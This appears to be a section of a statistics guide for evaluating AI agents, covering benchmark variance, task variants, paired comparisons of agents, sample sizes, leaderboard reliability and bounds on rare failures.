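When a benchmark tests only one variant of each task, an agent that operates programs through the screen can score well without being able to handle other variants. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote a script that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes regardless of what is on the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that always start from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the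 model 70.6%. On DigiWorld, their own benchmark of 15 mobile apps whose stored data, visual theme and opening screen vary, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

The script scores high on OSWorld because each task always starts from the same state. If replaying a successful run always works, the script passes every task that the model solved at least once in k recorded runs, so its expected score equals the model's pass@k. This doesn't mean the model was replaying anything, but a score from a fixed environment can't rule out that an agent has learned the answers to that particular test.

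The all-or-nothing pattern of the kettle example also appears in DigiWorld. D'Oro and colleagues call one combination of task values, data, theme and opening screen a configuration. In the results they used to calibrate their simulations, the success rate was 0% in about 68% of configurations and 100% in about 32%. If each configuration had the 20 runs that their protocol specifies, nearly all the variation in outcome came from differences between configurations rather than chance within them.

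### Three levels of variance

Milletarì and Kundu note that the calculation separating tasks from runs can be repeated at further levels. Suppose a test has M types of task, V randomly drawn variants of each type and n runs of each variant. Then

variance of the mean pass rate = τ₁²/M + τ₂²/(MV) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(MVn)

Here τ₁² measures how much the average success probability differs between types, and τ₂² measures how much θ differs between variants of the same type. More runs reduce only the last term, more variants reduce the last two, and more types reduce all three. For the kettle refund alone, τ₂² is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and execution noise is zero. A test with one randomly chosen variant therefore has a standard error of √0.21, or 46 percentage points, no matter how many runs it includes.

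If each of the shop's 40 tasks is one variant of a different type, the between-task variance of 0.122 is the sum of τ₁² and τ₂², and we can't tell from the results how much each contributes. The standard error of 5.8 points for the population is still right if each variant was drawn at random from what customers bring. If the task writers always chose the tidy version, with a patient customer who gives every detail, the standard error understates the error.

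Suppose the 0.122 splits evenly between types and variants. The shop could then spend its 400 runs as follows:

| Variants per type | Runs per variant | Standard error, 40 types as a sample | Standard error, these 40 types only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 5.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 2 | 4.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 1 | 4.4 points | 2.1 points |

The last column applies if the shop handles only these 40 types, so that only the choice of variant and the runs are random. Even then, running one variant ten times is a poor use of the budget for estimating an average.

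D'Oro and colleagues used DigiWorld's results to simulate what happens when a 95% bootstrap interval ignores a level of variation. When they resampled only the runs, the intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding task types raised it to 95%. They never resampled the 15 apps, so even the intervals that account for all three levels don't extend to other apps.

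### Repeated runs on OSWorld

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why an agent can fail a task it has already solved. Separate experiments on OSWorld changed the agent's randomness, the desktop and the instructions. In ten runs of each task, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. The main experiments used three runs of each task per setting, so pass^3 is the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three.

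They began by removing the agent's own randomness, using temperature 0 and server arithmetic that doesn't depend on the batch. In a further setting, the model also wrote a plan for each task and followed the same plan in every run. Three small models gave these values of pass^3:

| Model | Normal sampling | Deterministic | Deterministic, fixed plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
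| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Deterministic settings helped two models and hurt the third, but they did not make the runs identical. If the runs had been identical, every task would have passed three times or never, and pass^3 would have equalled the average success rate. For deterministic Qwen3-VL-8B, the average was 29.3% but pass^3 was only 16.6%. Something outside the model's sampling must still have differed, perhaps how quickly a window opened. The benefit of a fixed plan is unclear. For UI-TARS, the paper reports a significant net gain of 14 tasks over normal sampling, but the rise in pass^3 equals only about six tasks.

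Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues next altered the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which should affect whether a task is possible. They compared three runs on the usual desktop with another set of three, which reused one of those runs and added one run on each of two altered desktops. Pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a statistically significant drop, and from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5, which could be chance. It barely changed for Kimi K2.5.

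These comparisons understate the effect because one of every three runs used the unaltered desktop. Claude's average success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%. If the unaltered run was typical, the two altered runs averaged about 66%, so the real drop was about 4 percentage points. The properties changed together, so nobody can tell from this experiment which one mattered.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect. One OSWorld task asks the agent to make Times New Roman "the default font". GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, which is a reasonable reading, but the grader checks the default for all new documents. The researchers gave GPT-5 the grading code and had it rewrite each instruction, adding only details that the grader checks. They also tested the original instructions with up to five retries after a failure. In one version, the agent learned only that it had failed.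 In the other, a simulated user who knew the grading rules told it what was wrong. The table again shows pass^3.

| Model | Original | Clarified | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with one attempt at a clear instruction than with repeated attempts at an unclear one. Kimi gained much more from retries. The retry results depend on help that few customers could give, since the simulated user sometimes named the exact setting the grader would check.

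Some of the gain from clarification comes from telling the agent what a faulty grader accepts. One task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines, but its grader accepts only three addresses. With the instruction rewritten to ask for three, the agent succeeded in all three runs, up from none of three, but it was no better at what the original user wanted. The 12-point gain for GPT-5 therefore comes partly from resolving ambiguous requests, which customers will also make, and partly from working around grading errors, which exist only in the test.

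The last experiment began with the clarified instructions and gave the agent a plan drawn from its earlier graded runs of the same task. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round, then rose to 66.2% after the second. These results suggest that the choice of approach affects reliability, but the plans also gave the agents practice on the test item. It is unknown whether the plans would help with a new variant.

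### Paraphrases, faults and new appearances

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, changed the wording of tasks without adding information. They tested 15 models on the 165 GAIA questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose grading had passed an audit. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. In separate tests, the harness made tools fail with probability 0.2, or changed the names and formats in the tools' interfaces. For each kind of change, the robustness score is

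min(success rate with the change / success rate without it, 1)

so a fall from 60% to 54% scores 0.9. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and formats, while paraphrasing separated them. An agent could therefore cope with a failed tool and still stumble over a reworded request. The faults and formats were only a small selection, though, and Rabanser and colleagues call for benchmarks that can generate many more.

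The score is capped at 1, so chance pulls its average below 1 even for an agent that the change doesn't affect. The score also compares only averages, so it can miss changes that a task-by-task comparison would reveal. An agent that solved one half of the tasks in the original wording and the other half in the paraphrases would score 1, although every result had changed.

Appearance can matter as much as wording. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agents on 15 simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in eight versions of the same apps. The versions included a dark theme, an ornate font, German text and misleading descriptions. The small model Kimi-VL's average success rate ranged from 4% to 63% across versions. When sending a message, Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate ranged from 20% to 75%.

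With three runs of each task, chance might separate the best and worst of eight versions by 10 or 20 points, but not by 59. The larger problem is interpreting the range, because Kimi-VL did worst with German text and with deliberately misleading descriptions, and few users will encounter the latter. The versions that lowered success also differed between models. For example, only UI-TARS did worse with the dark theme. Developers therefore can't assume that a list of variants that are difficult for someone else's agent covers those that are difficult for their own.

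### Writing and checking variants

The shop builds variants by first listing what differs between real requests: the customer's wording, the values in the order, the starting state of the records, the customer's behaviour and any tool faults. Past conversations are the best source for this list. The shop then writes each task as a template whose details can change.

Researchers in two related fields have used templates to vary tasks. Procgen, a 2020 benchmark for reinforcement learning, generates new levels of 16 simple games, so researchers can test an agent on levels it never saw in training. GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned school mathematics questions into templates, and language models did worse when only the numbers changed.

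An agent task is harder to vary because its records and grader must change with it. In the Davis task, lowering the bottle's price to $40 would make the exchange save more than the return, so a grader that still checks for the return would fail every correct run. *ClawForge* (2026), a generator of command-line tasks, avoids this by producing the instruction, starting state, reference solution and checks from one specification. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) similarly uses a language model to write new starting data and expected outputs for each variant of a phone task, while the apps and workflow stay the same.

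It is difficult to generate task variants from old benchmarks. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an attempt with OSWorld's 369 tasks. Removing the infeasible tasks left 332, and all 332 allowed new starting states. Only 93 allowed new values, mainly because the graders of 161 others compare the agent's work with a fixed reference file that the researchers couldn't regenerate.

User behaviour is easier to vary because the correct actions can stay the same. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) rewrites customer scripts so that the customer demands a refund that is against the rules, suggests plausible but wrong details, or controls when the agent learns each fact. The researchers designed these scripts to expose weaknesses, so failure rates on them don't apply to ordinary customers.

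Every variant then needs checking. DigiWorld has over 3.2 million configurations, too many to inspect by hand, so its software checks that the names and values in a task match the stored data, that the task is possible (for example, that the account holds enough money for the transfer) and that the starting state doesn't already satisfy the goal. The shop could do something similar by using a reference solution for each variant and checking that the grader passes the solution and fails the untouched records.

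Rewriting only the instruction can break a task too. Of the 361 instructions that GPT-5 clarified for Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 20 made the task impossible and 5 made it trivial. In one case, the user wanted a dim picture brightened, but the grading function had "brightness decrease" in its name and GPT-5's version asked for a darker picture. In another, the new instruction included the web address that the agent was supposed to find. The researchers found these errors by running two models on the original and rewritten instructions and reviewing tasks whose results shifted sharply. That method will miss errors that change success only a little.

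### Choosing which variants to run

Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, so the shop has to choose which to test. *Random sampling* draws each combination about as often as it occurs in use, but it may miss rare settings. If 10% of customers change their minds halfway, a random sample of 20 variants has a 12% chance of including no such customers.

*Stratified sampling* divides the variants into groups, draws a fixed number from each and weights the results by the groups' real frequencies. If 10% of customers change their minds, and the agent succeeds with 20% of them and 70% of steady customers, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 65%. With ten single-run variants from each group, the standard error is 13 points, compared with 11 for 20 random variants, but the shop gets ten results for the rare group instead of about two. Drawing 18 variants from the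 steady group and 2 from the rare one keeps the real proportions and gives a standard error of 10 points, slightly better than random sampling.

*Covering all pairs* means choosing a small set of variants in which every setting of one factor occurs with every setting of every other. Six variants are enough for the kettle refund:

| Variant | Order number missing | Two kettles in order | Earlier refund on record | Customer changes mind | Payment tool fails once |
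|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

This design is good for finding faults that two factors cause together. Ullrich and colleagues mostly varied one factor at a time, but in one experiment they combined app versions with screen resolutions. UI-TARS usually did better at high resolution, but with the dark theme, high resolution reduced its success. Changing only the theme or only the resolution could not have shown that. The design can still miss faults that need three factors. For example, no variant in the table combines a missing order number, two kettles and a change of mind.

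The average over an all-pairs set doesn't estimate the success rate in use, because it gives rare settings too much weight. Half the variants in the table have a customer who changes their mind, so at the success rates above, the average would be about 45% instead of 65%. The shop might run the six variants while developing the agent and draw a random or stratified sample when it needs a success rate.

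Whatever the design, the results for each factor should appear alongside the average. The cleanest comparison uses pairs of variants that differ in only one factor. D'Oro and colleagues did this in DigiWorld and found average shifts of 9 to 21 points for every factor, with no factor dominating. They averaged the size of the shifts regardless of direction, so chance alone would produce a figure above zero. The shifts need to be compared with those between repeated runs of the same configuration.

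Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied one disturbance at a time in their grid game, with all the others switched off. They also pooled games from all their experiments in a regression that predicts wins from nine features. The regression uses every game to estimate every effect, but it misses interactions unless the analyst includes them. The one-factor tests are easier to interpret, but with only five games per setting, a success rate can have a standard error of 22 percentage points.

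### Kinds of failure not yet seen

No sample includes every variant, but the failures it does include can help estimate how much is missing. Suppose the shop reads 50 failed runs, each from a different randomly drawn request, and sorts them into types, such as refunding the wrong item. Six types appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure is of a new type is the number of types seen once, n₁, divided by the number of failures, N:

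n₁ / N = 6/50 = 12%

Six of the 50 failures are of a type that appears nowhere among the other 49. If someone had read all but one of the failures, with the one left out picked at random, its type would therefore have been new to them 12% of the time. Strictly, this estimates the chance that the next failure is of a new type after 49 failures, not 50, but one more makes little difference.

The estimate is rough. Its standard error is about √(n₁ + 2n₂) / N, where n₂ is the number of types that appear exactly twice. With four such types, the standard error is 7.5 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from near zero to about 27%. If the agent fails 37% of the time, the central estimate means about 4% of all runs will fail in a way the shop hasn't seen. The same method works for routes. If three routes each appear once in 100 independent runs of a task, about 3% of future runs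 will take a route nobody has seen.

The estimate would be too low if the shop counted repeated runs of a task as separate failures. Of the 148 failures in its original test, 60 came from the six tasks the agent never solved. If a task fails in the same way ten times, that type of failure has a count of ten, even if no other request would ever produce it, so too few types have a count of one. The shop should use one failed run per task. It should also decide how finely to divide the types before counting, because if it treats every failure as unique, the estimate is 100%.

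Good–Turing assumes that future failures come from the same source as the 50 in the sample. A new product line, a different simulated customer or an update to the model breaks that assumption. So does a change in any other factor that the test held fixed.

Suppose every test customer writes in English. Agent A succeeds with 63% of English requests and 63% of German requests. Agent B behaves exactly like A in English but fails every German request. Any set of English results is equally likely from either agent, so no interval, hierarchical model or Good–Turing estimate based on those results can distinguish them. If 10% of real customers write in German, A will succeed 63% of the time and B about 57%. The shop needs only a few German requests to find out which agent it has, because A would fail five randomly chosen ones in a row less than 1% of the time.

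## Comparing two agents

In a small test, one agent can succeed twice as often as another without being any better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that an early checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 runs. A newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, which quotes AISI.

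The exact 95% intervals for the two success rates are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. *Fisher's exact test* compares the counts directly. If the checkpoints were equally good, any nine of the 20 runs would have been equally likely to be the successes, and the earlier checkpoint would have had three or fewer of them 18.5% of the time. A gap at least as large in the other direction is just as likely, so the *p-value*, the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good agents, is about 0.37. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

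These counts alone don't show whether the two checkpoints' success rates differ. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a 95% interval for the change from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 60. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, about 40 runs of each checkpoint would give an 80% chance of a significant result.

Other evidence points to progress. The newer checkpoint completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs. If the earlier checkpoint had failed ten runs there, an exact test combining both networks would give a p-value of about 0.07. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* bases its claim of rapid progress on a separate suite of narrower tasks. A fair comparison also needs the same limit on generated text, because the earlier checkpoint was still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens.

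Two agents' success rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap is not a substitute for testing the difference. For example, if two agents score 60% and 70% on separate sets of tasks, each with a standard error of 3 points, their 95% intervals overlap slightly. But the difference has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 18 points and excludes zero.

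### Pairing by task

Suppose the shop changes its agent's harness and runs the new version ten times on each of the same 40 tasks. The new version succeeds in 280 of 400 runs, or 70%, compared with 63% before. The table shows how the number of successes changed on each task.

| Change in successes out of 10 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
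| Number of tasks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Both versions ran on the same tasks, so if the shop had happened to pick hard ones, both scores would be low and the difference between them would barely change. For the task population, the old score has a standard error of 5.8 points and the new one 5.7. Treating the scores as independent ignores the shared tasks and gives a standard error of 8.1 points for the difference, with an interval from −9 to 23.

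A *paired* analysis takes this into account. Let dᵢ be the new pass rate on task i minus the old one. With M tasks,

variance of the mean of d = [Var(p_new) + Var(p_old) − 2 Cov(p_new, p_old)] / M

In terms of the two standard errors and the correlation r between the pass rates, this becomes

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

In the shop's results, r is 0.89 and the paired standard error is 2.7 points. A simpler way to get the same standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the 40 differences, 17.1 points, by √40. The interval for the 7-point gain is now about 2 to 12 points. To match that precision with separate sets of tasks, the shop would need about nine times as many tasks for each version.

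Miller points out that pairing helps to the extent that the agents agree on which tasks are easy and which are hard. If their success probabilities are unrelated, it makes no difference. If each agent is good at what the other is bad at, the paired standard error is larger, and the unpaired one is too small. Pairing can't cancel execution noise, because the two agents' runs are independent. The number of runs per task therefore matters a great deal, as the shop's variances show:

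| Runs per task | Unpaired standard error | Paired standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 10 | 8.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Unlimited | 7.8 points | 1.5 points |

With ten runs per task, execution noise makes up only 9% of the variance of the old version's score but 70% of the variance of the paired difference. Repeated runs therefore help much more when comparing two agents than when estimating one agent's success rate. If the comparison is limited to these 40 tasks, execution noise is the only source of variance, and the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points.

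Readers can do a paired analysis only if they have both agents' results for each task or the correlation between the two agents' results. Miller recommends publishing the difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever an evaluation covers two or more models.

### Tests for paired results

If each agent attempts each task once, a task has four possible outcomes: both agents pass, both fail, only the first passes, or only the second passes. *McNemar's test* uses only the tasks that exactly one agent passes. If the agents are equally good on every task, each agent is equally likely to be the one that passes such a task.

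Suppose the shop had run each version only once on each task, and both versions passed 20 tasks and failed 8. Of the other 12, the new version alone passed 9 and the old version alone passed 3. The scores are then 29 and 23 out of 40, a gap of 15 percentage points. A fair coin tossed 12 times splits 9 to 3 or more unevenly about 15% of the time, so the p-value is 0.15. The same test was used earlier to calculate the 22% for the six search questions on which Zhai and colleagues' agents disagreed.

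An evaluator who runs each agent ten times on each of 40 tasks should not pair up the two agents' runs and apply McNemar's test to all 400 pairs. Because the pairs come from only 40 tasks, the p-value would usually be too small for a conclusion about new tasks.

The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* uses one difference per task. It drops the tasks with no change, ranks the rest by the size of the change and adds up the ranks of the gains and of the losses separately. Tied tasks share the average of their ranks. In the shop's data, 22 tasks changed. Eight of them changed by one success, so each gets rank 4.5, the average of ranks 1 to 8. The ranks of the 16 gains add up to 199.5 and those of the six losses to 53.5. If gains and losses of the same size were equally likely, each sum would average 126.5, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

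This test doesn't estimate the average gain, so an agent that improved slightly on most tasks and became much worse on a few could get a significant result with no change in its mean. A *sign-flip permutation test* is closer to the shop's question because it uses the mean difference. The evaluator randomly reverses the sign of each task's difference, recalculates the mean and repeats this thousands of times. About 2% of the recalculated means are at least 7 points from zero. The evaluator should report the interval from the paired standard error with either test, since a p-value doesn't show whether the gain is large enough to matter.

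### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues used the spread between sweeps in their 60,000 software-repair runs to calculate how many sweeps a comparison would need. If σ is the standard deviation of one agent's score between sweeps, the difference between two agents' averages over n sweeps has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference Δ with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a result significant at the 0.05 level, Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

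n = 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)²

The columns below use the lowest, middle and highest values of σ in their experiments.

| True difference | Sweeps per agent, σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 sweeps per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. A sweep covers 500 tasks, so 36 sweeps are 18,000 runs for each agent. Raising the power to 95% increases the number of sweeps needed to detect a 2-point gain from 9 to 15.

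The smallest entries are optimistic because the formula assumes that the evaluator knows σ. An evaluator who estimates σ from two sweeps per agent would need an observed difference of 4.3 standard errors for significance, instead of 1.96.

These numbers hold only for the fixed benchmark, because σ contains no variation from the choice of tasks.

Miller gives a formula for new tasks. If agents A and B attempt each task K_A and K_B times, the number of tasks needed is

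M = 2.80² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / Δ²

Here ω² is the variance between tasks in the true difference, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average execution noise in one run of each agent. In Miller's example, there is no execution noise, and the two agents' scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is therefore 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and about 727 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference. Miller mistakenly gives ω² as 1/9 and concludes that 969 questions are needed.

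For the shop, ω² is about 0.009, and the execution noise is 0.114 for the old version and 0.092 for the new one. Detecting a 5-point gain on new tasks would take about 93 tasks with ten runs each, or 675 tasks with one run each, which is fewer runs but over seven times as many tasks. The shop could detect a 5-point gain on its existing 40 tasks with 17 sweeps, but the result would apply only to those tasks. All these figures are rough because the shop estimated ω² from 40 differences.

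### A fine-tuned model on Thinkingbox

Milletarì and Kundu used the business tasks in Thinkingbox to compare Qwen3.8-27B with a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. The last three columns show the number of tasks on which the fine-tuned model's pass rate was higher, lower or the same.

| Line of business | Tasks | Base | Fine-tuned | Gain in points (standard error) | Higher | Lower | Same |
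|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel booking | 104 | 53.4% | 62.7% | 9.3 (1.1) | 62 | 24 | 18 |
| Car insurance | 100 | 47.9% | 56.5% | 8.6 (1.1) | 58 | 28 | 14 |
| Consulting services | 101 | 45.7% | 54.5% | 8.8 (1.1) | 57 | 30 | 14 |
| Retail | 98 | 64.0% | 67.9% | 3.9 (0.8) | 45 | 16 | 37 |
| Banking support | 104 | 47.9% | 62.4% | 14.5 (1.2) | 69 | 28 | 7 |

The average rose in every line of business, but the pass rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks. A company that relied on one of those tasks might be worse off with the fine-tuned model. Some of the declines are due to chance, though. If both models had a success probability of 0.5 on a task and each ran it 20 times, the fine-tuned model would score lower 44% of the time.

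On 164 tasks, the approximate 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Only about 25 would do so if nothing had changed, so many of the changes must be real. Milletarì and Kundu do not report how many of the 164 were declines. Fresh runs of the 126 tasks would show which ones the fine-tuned model really does worse on.

The gain mostly disappeared when the models had several attempts. The intervals for the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 both included zero, while the estimates of pass^k rose. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without greatly widening the range of solvable tasks. Zhai and colleagues concluded the opposite about their search agents. Neither result is conclusive, because Zhai and colleagues' evidence was weak, and intervals that include zero, as these do, can also include a worthwhile gain.

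The standard errors of the gains look too small for a conclusion about new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu describe them as following their two-level method, which includes variation between tasks. In travel booking, the published means and standard errors imply an average execution noise of about 0.136 per run for the base model and 0.107 for the fine-tuned one. If each model ran each task 20 times, as in the original Thinkingbox study, execution noise alone would give the gain a standard error of

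√((0.136 + 0.107) / (20 × 104)) = 0.011

or 1.1 points, which is the published figure. The same calculation comes within about 0.1 points of the published figure in the other four lines of business too. The standard errors therefore seem to cover only chance in the runs on these particular tasks.

To cover new tasks, the standard errors would also have to include how much the true gain varies from task to task. If the true gain had a standard deviation of 20 points across travel booking tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 points instead of 1.1, and the 9.3-point gain would still be convincing. In retail, where fewer tasks changed, a standard deviation of 10 points would raise the standard error from 0.8 to 1.3, and the 3.9-point gain would also still be convincing. The training probably helps on similar new tasks, but the size of the gain is less certain than the published standard errors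 indicate.

An unpaired analysis would have made the opposite error. It gives the travel-booking gain a standard error of 4.8 points, which leaves that gain just short of significance, so only the banking gain would have been significant.

### Choosing the best of many

Developers often compare many versions of an agent and keep the one with the highest score. That score is usually higher than the version's true success rate, because the winner tends to have benefited from luck. Suppose the shop runs one sweep of its 40 tasks with each of ten prompts, and all ten have a true success rate of 63%. A sweep's score has a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, and the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score would therefore average about 71%, which is 8 points above the true rate.

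With ten sweeps of each prompt, the expected excess falls from about 8 points to 2.6. The shop can remove the remaining excess by running the winner again and reporting only the new runs. But if the developers rewrote the prompts after reading failures on the 40 tasks, fresh runs of those tasks would still overstate success on new requests. The shop would then need to base its final estimate on tasks not used in development.

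Keeping only significant results has a similar effect. If a change truly adds 2 points and the standard error is 2.7, the observed gain must exceed 5.3 points to be significant. The shop would detect such a change only about one time in nine, and whenever it did, it would overestimate the gain by a factor of at least 2.6.

Comparing many agents also makes some look better by chance. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests of changes that do nothing, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, but it misses more real improvements. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which may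 be acceptable for a first screening if the evaluator retests every apparent improvement.

The count should include every comparison the developers made, even those they don't publish. A reader who sees only the winning prompt can't tell how many others the developers tried.

### Ranking agents and ranking models

A leaderboard compares many agents, and readers often treat its order as a ranking of the underlying models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the data support that interpretation, using results from 22 benchmarks. Nine came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public collection of agent evaluations, and 13 came from another collection, the Harbor Index. The HAL data contain 29,923 runs with 13 harnesses and 54 models, where different reasoning settings of the same model count as separate models.

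Their method is *generalizability theory*, which divides the variation in scores among its sources, such as models, harnesses and tasks, and then calculates how well a ranking would hold up if some of those changed. *Reliability* is the share of variance in the compared scores that comes from the differences of interest:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + error variance)

The reliability coefficient is 1 if the scores contain no relevant error and 0 if they contain only error. What counts as error depends on what the evaluator is ranking. Some models work especially well with a particular harness. A company choosing a complete agent benefits from that match, so the match counts as signal. It counts as error for someone ranking models, because a different harness might reverse the order.

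With t tasks and h harnesses, the error variance for a ranking of models is

V(model × task)/t + V(model × harness)/h + V(residual)/(t × h)

Each V is a variance. V(model × task), for example, measures how much models differ in which tasks are hard for them, and the residual is the variance the other terms don't explain. Adding tasks reduces the first and last terms but not the middle one.

Suppose the variance between models is 0.5, the model × task variance is 0.8, the model × harness variance is 0.4 and the residual is 3.29. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, the error variance is 0.016 + 0.2 + 0.033 = 0.249, and the reliability is 0.5/0.749, or 0.67. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.71. Using four harnesses with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.79.

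The HAL results show the same pattern. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of agents, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models. With unlimited tasks of the same kind, the reliability of the model rankings would have risen by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of models under two harnesses would agree if both harnesses used the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers. The estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For example, the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577.

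Spreading tasks over several benchmarks improves the reliability of a ranking meant to cover many kinds of work more than adding tasks to one benchmark does. With the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project that reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. Their model estimates matched the rankings on four outside benchmarks more closely than simple average scores did, but with 6 to 20 models in each comparison, none of the four differences was statistically significant.

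A leaderboard with a reliability above 0.93 can still put agents with similar scores in the wrong order. Reliability is high partly because the agents differ widely in ability. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 15 points and the reliability were 0.95, each score would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. With independent errors, the difference between two agents would have a standard error of 4.9 points, so the order of agents only a few points apart would remain uncertain. The reliability coefficients also describe success on a log-odds scale, so they apply only approximately to the percentages in a published table.

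The HAL data contain few repeated runs of the same model and harness on the same task, so one failure could mean that this combination always fails the task or that it was unlucky once. Hardy and colleagues therefore can't separate execution noise from the particular difficulty a task poses for one combination, and both end up in the residual. The distinction matters for getting more precise scores on the existing tasks, because repeated runs would reduce only the noise. Rerunning a random sample of the combinations on the same tasks would begin to separate the two.

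## Failures too rare to appear in the test

Some failures would matter to the shop even if they happened only once in thousands of conversations. One is sending a refund to the wrong customer. Suppose none of the 400 test runs did this. A clean record can't show that the failure rate is zero, but it limits how high the rate can plausibly be. (The Good–Turing estimate covers kinds of failure that nobody has seen or named, while this limit is for one failure that the evaluator has named in advance.)

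### What a clean record shows

Let f be the probability of the failure in one run. If the runs are independent, all n of them are clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, at least one failure would have appeared more than 95% of the time. The exact intervals used earlier for single tasks split the 5% equally between the lower and upper ends, so their upper limit after many runs without a failure is about 3.7/n.

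For 400 clean runs, the limit is 0.75%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the shop needs 2,995 clean runs.

An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of what the shop allows, still has a 26% chance of failing this test, because one failure in 2,995 runs is enough to fail it. The shop could instead plan about 4,740 runs and allow one failure, and this agent would then pass 92% of the time. The shop has to choose between the two plans before it starts. If it extended the shorter test only after seeing a failure, it would pass an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

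The limit of 3/n also depends on three conditions, and the shop's test may not meet any of them.

The runs must be independent draws from the population, but the shop's 400 runs cover only 40 tasks. If the failure always happens on some tasks and never on others, repeating a task adds no information, and 40 tasks without a failure give an upper limit of 7.2% on the failure rate for new requests. The limit of 0.75% still holds for the average failure rate over these 40 tasks.

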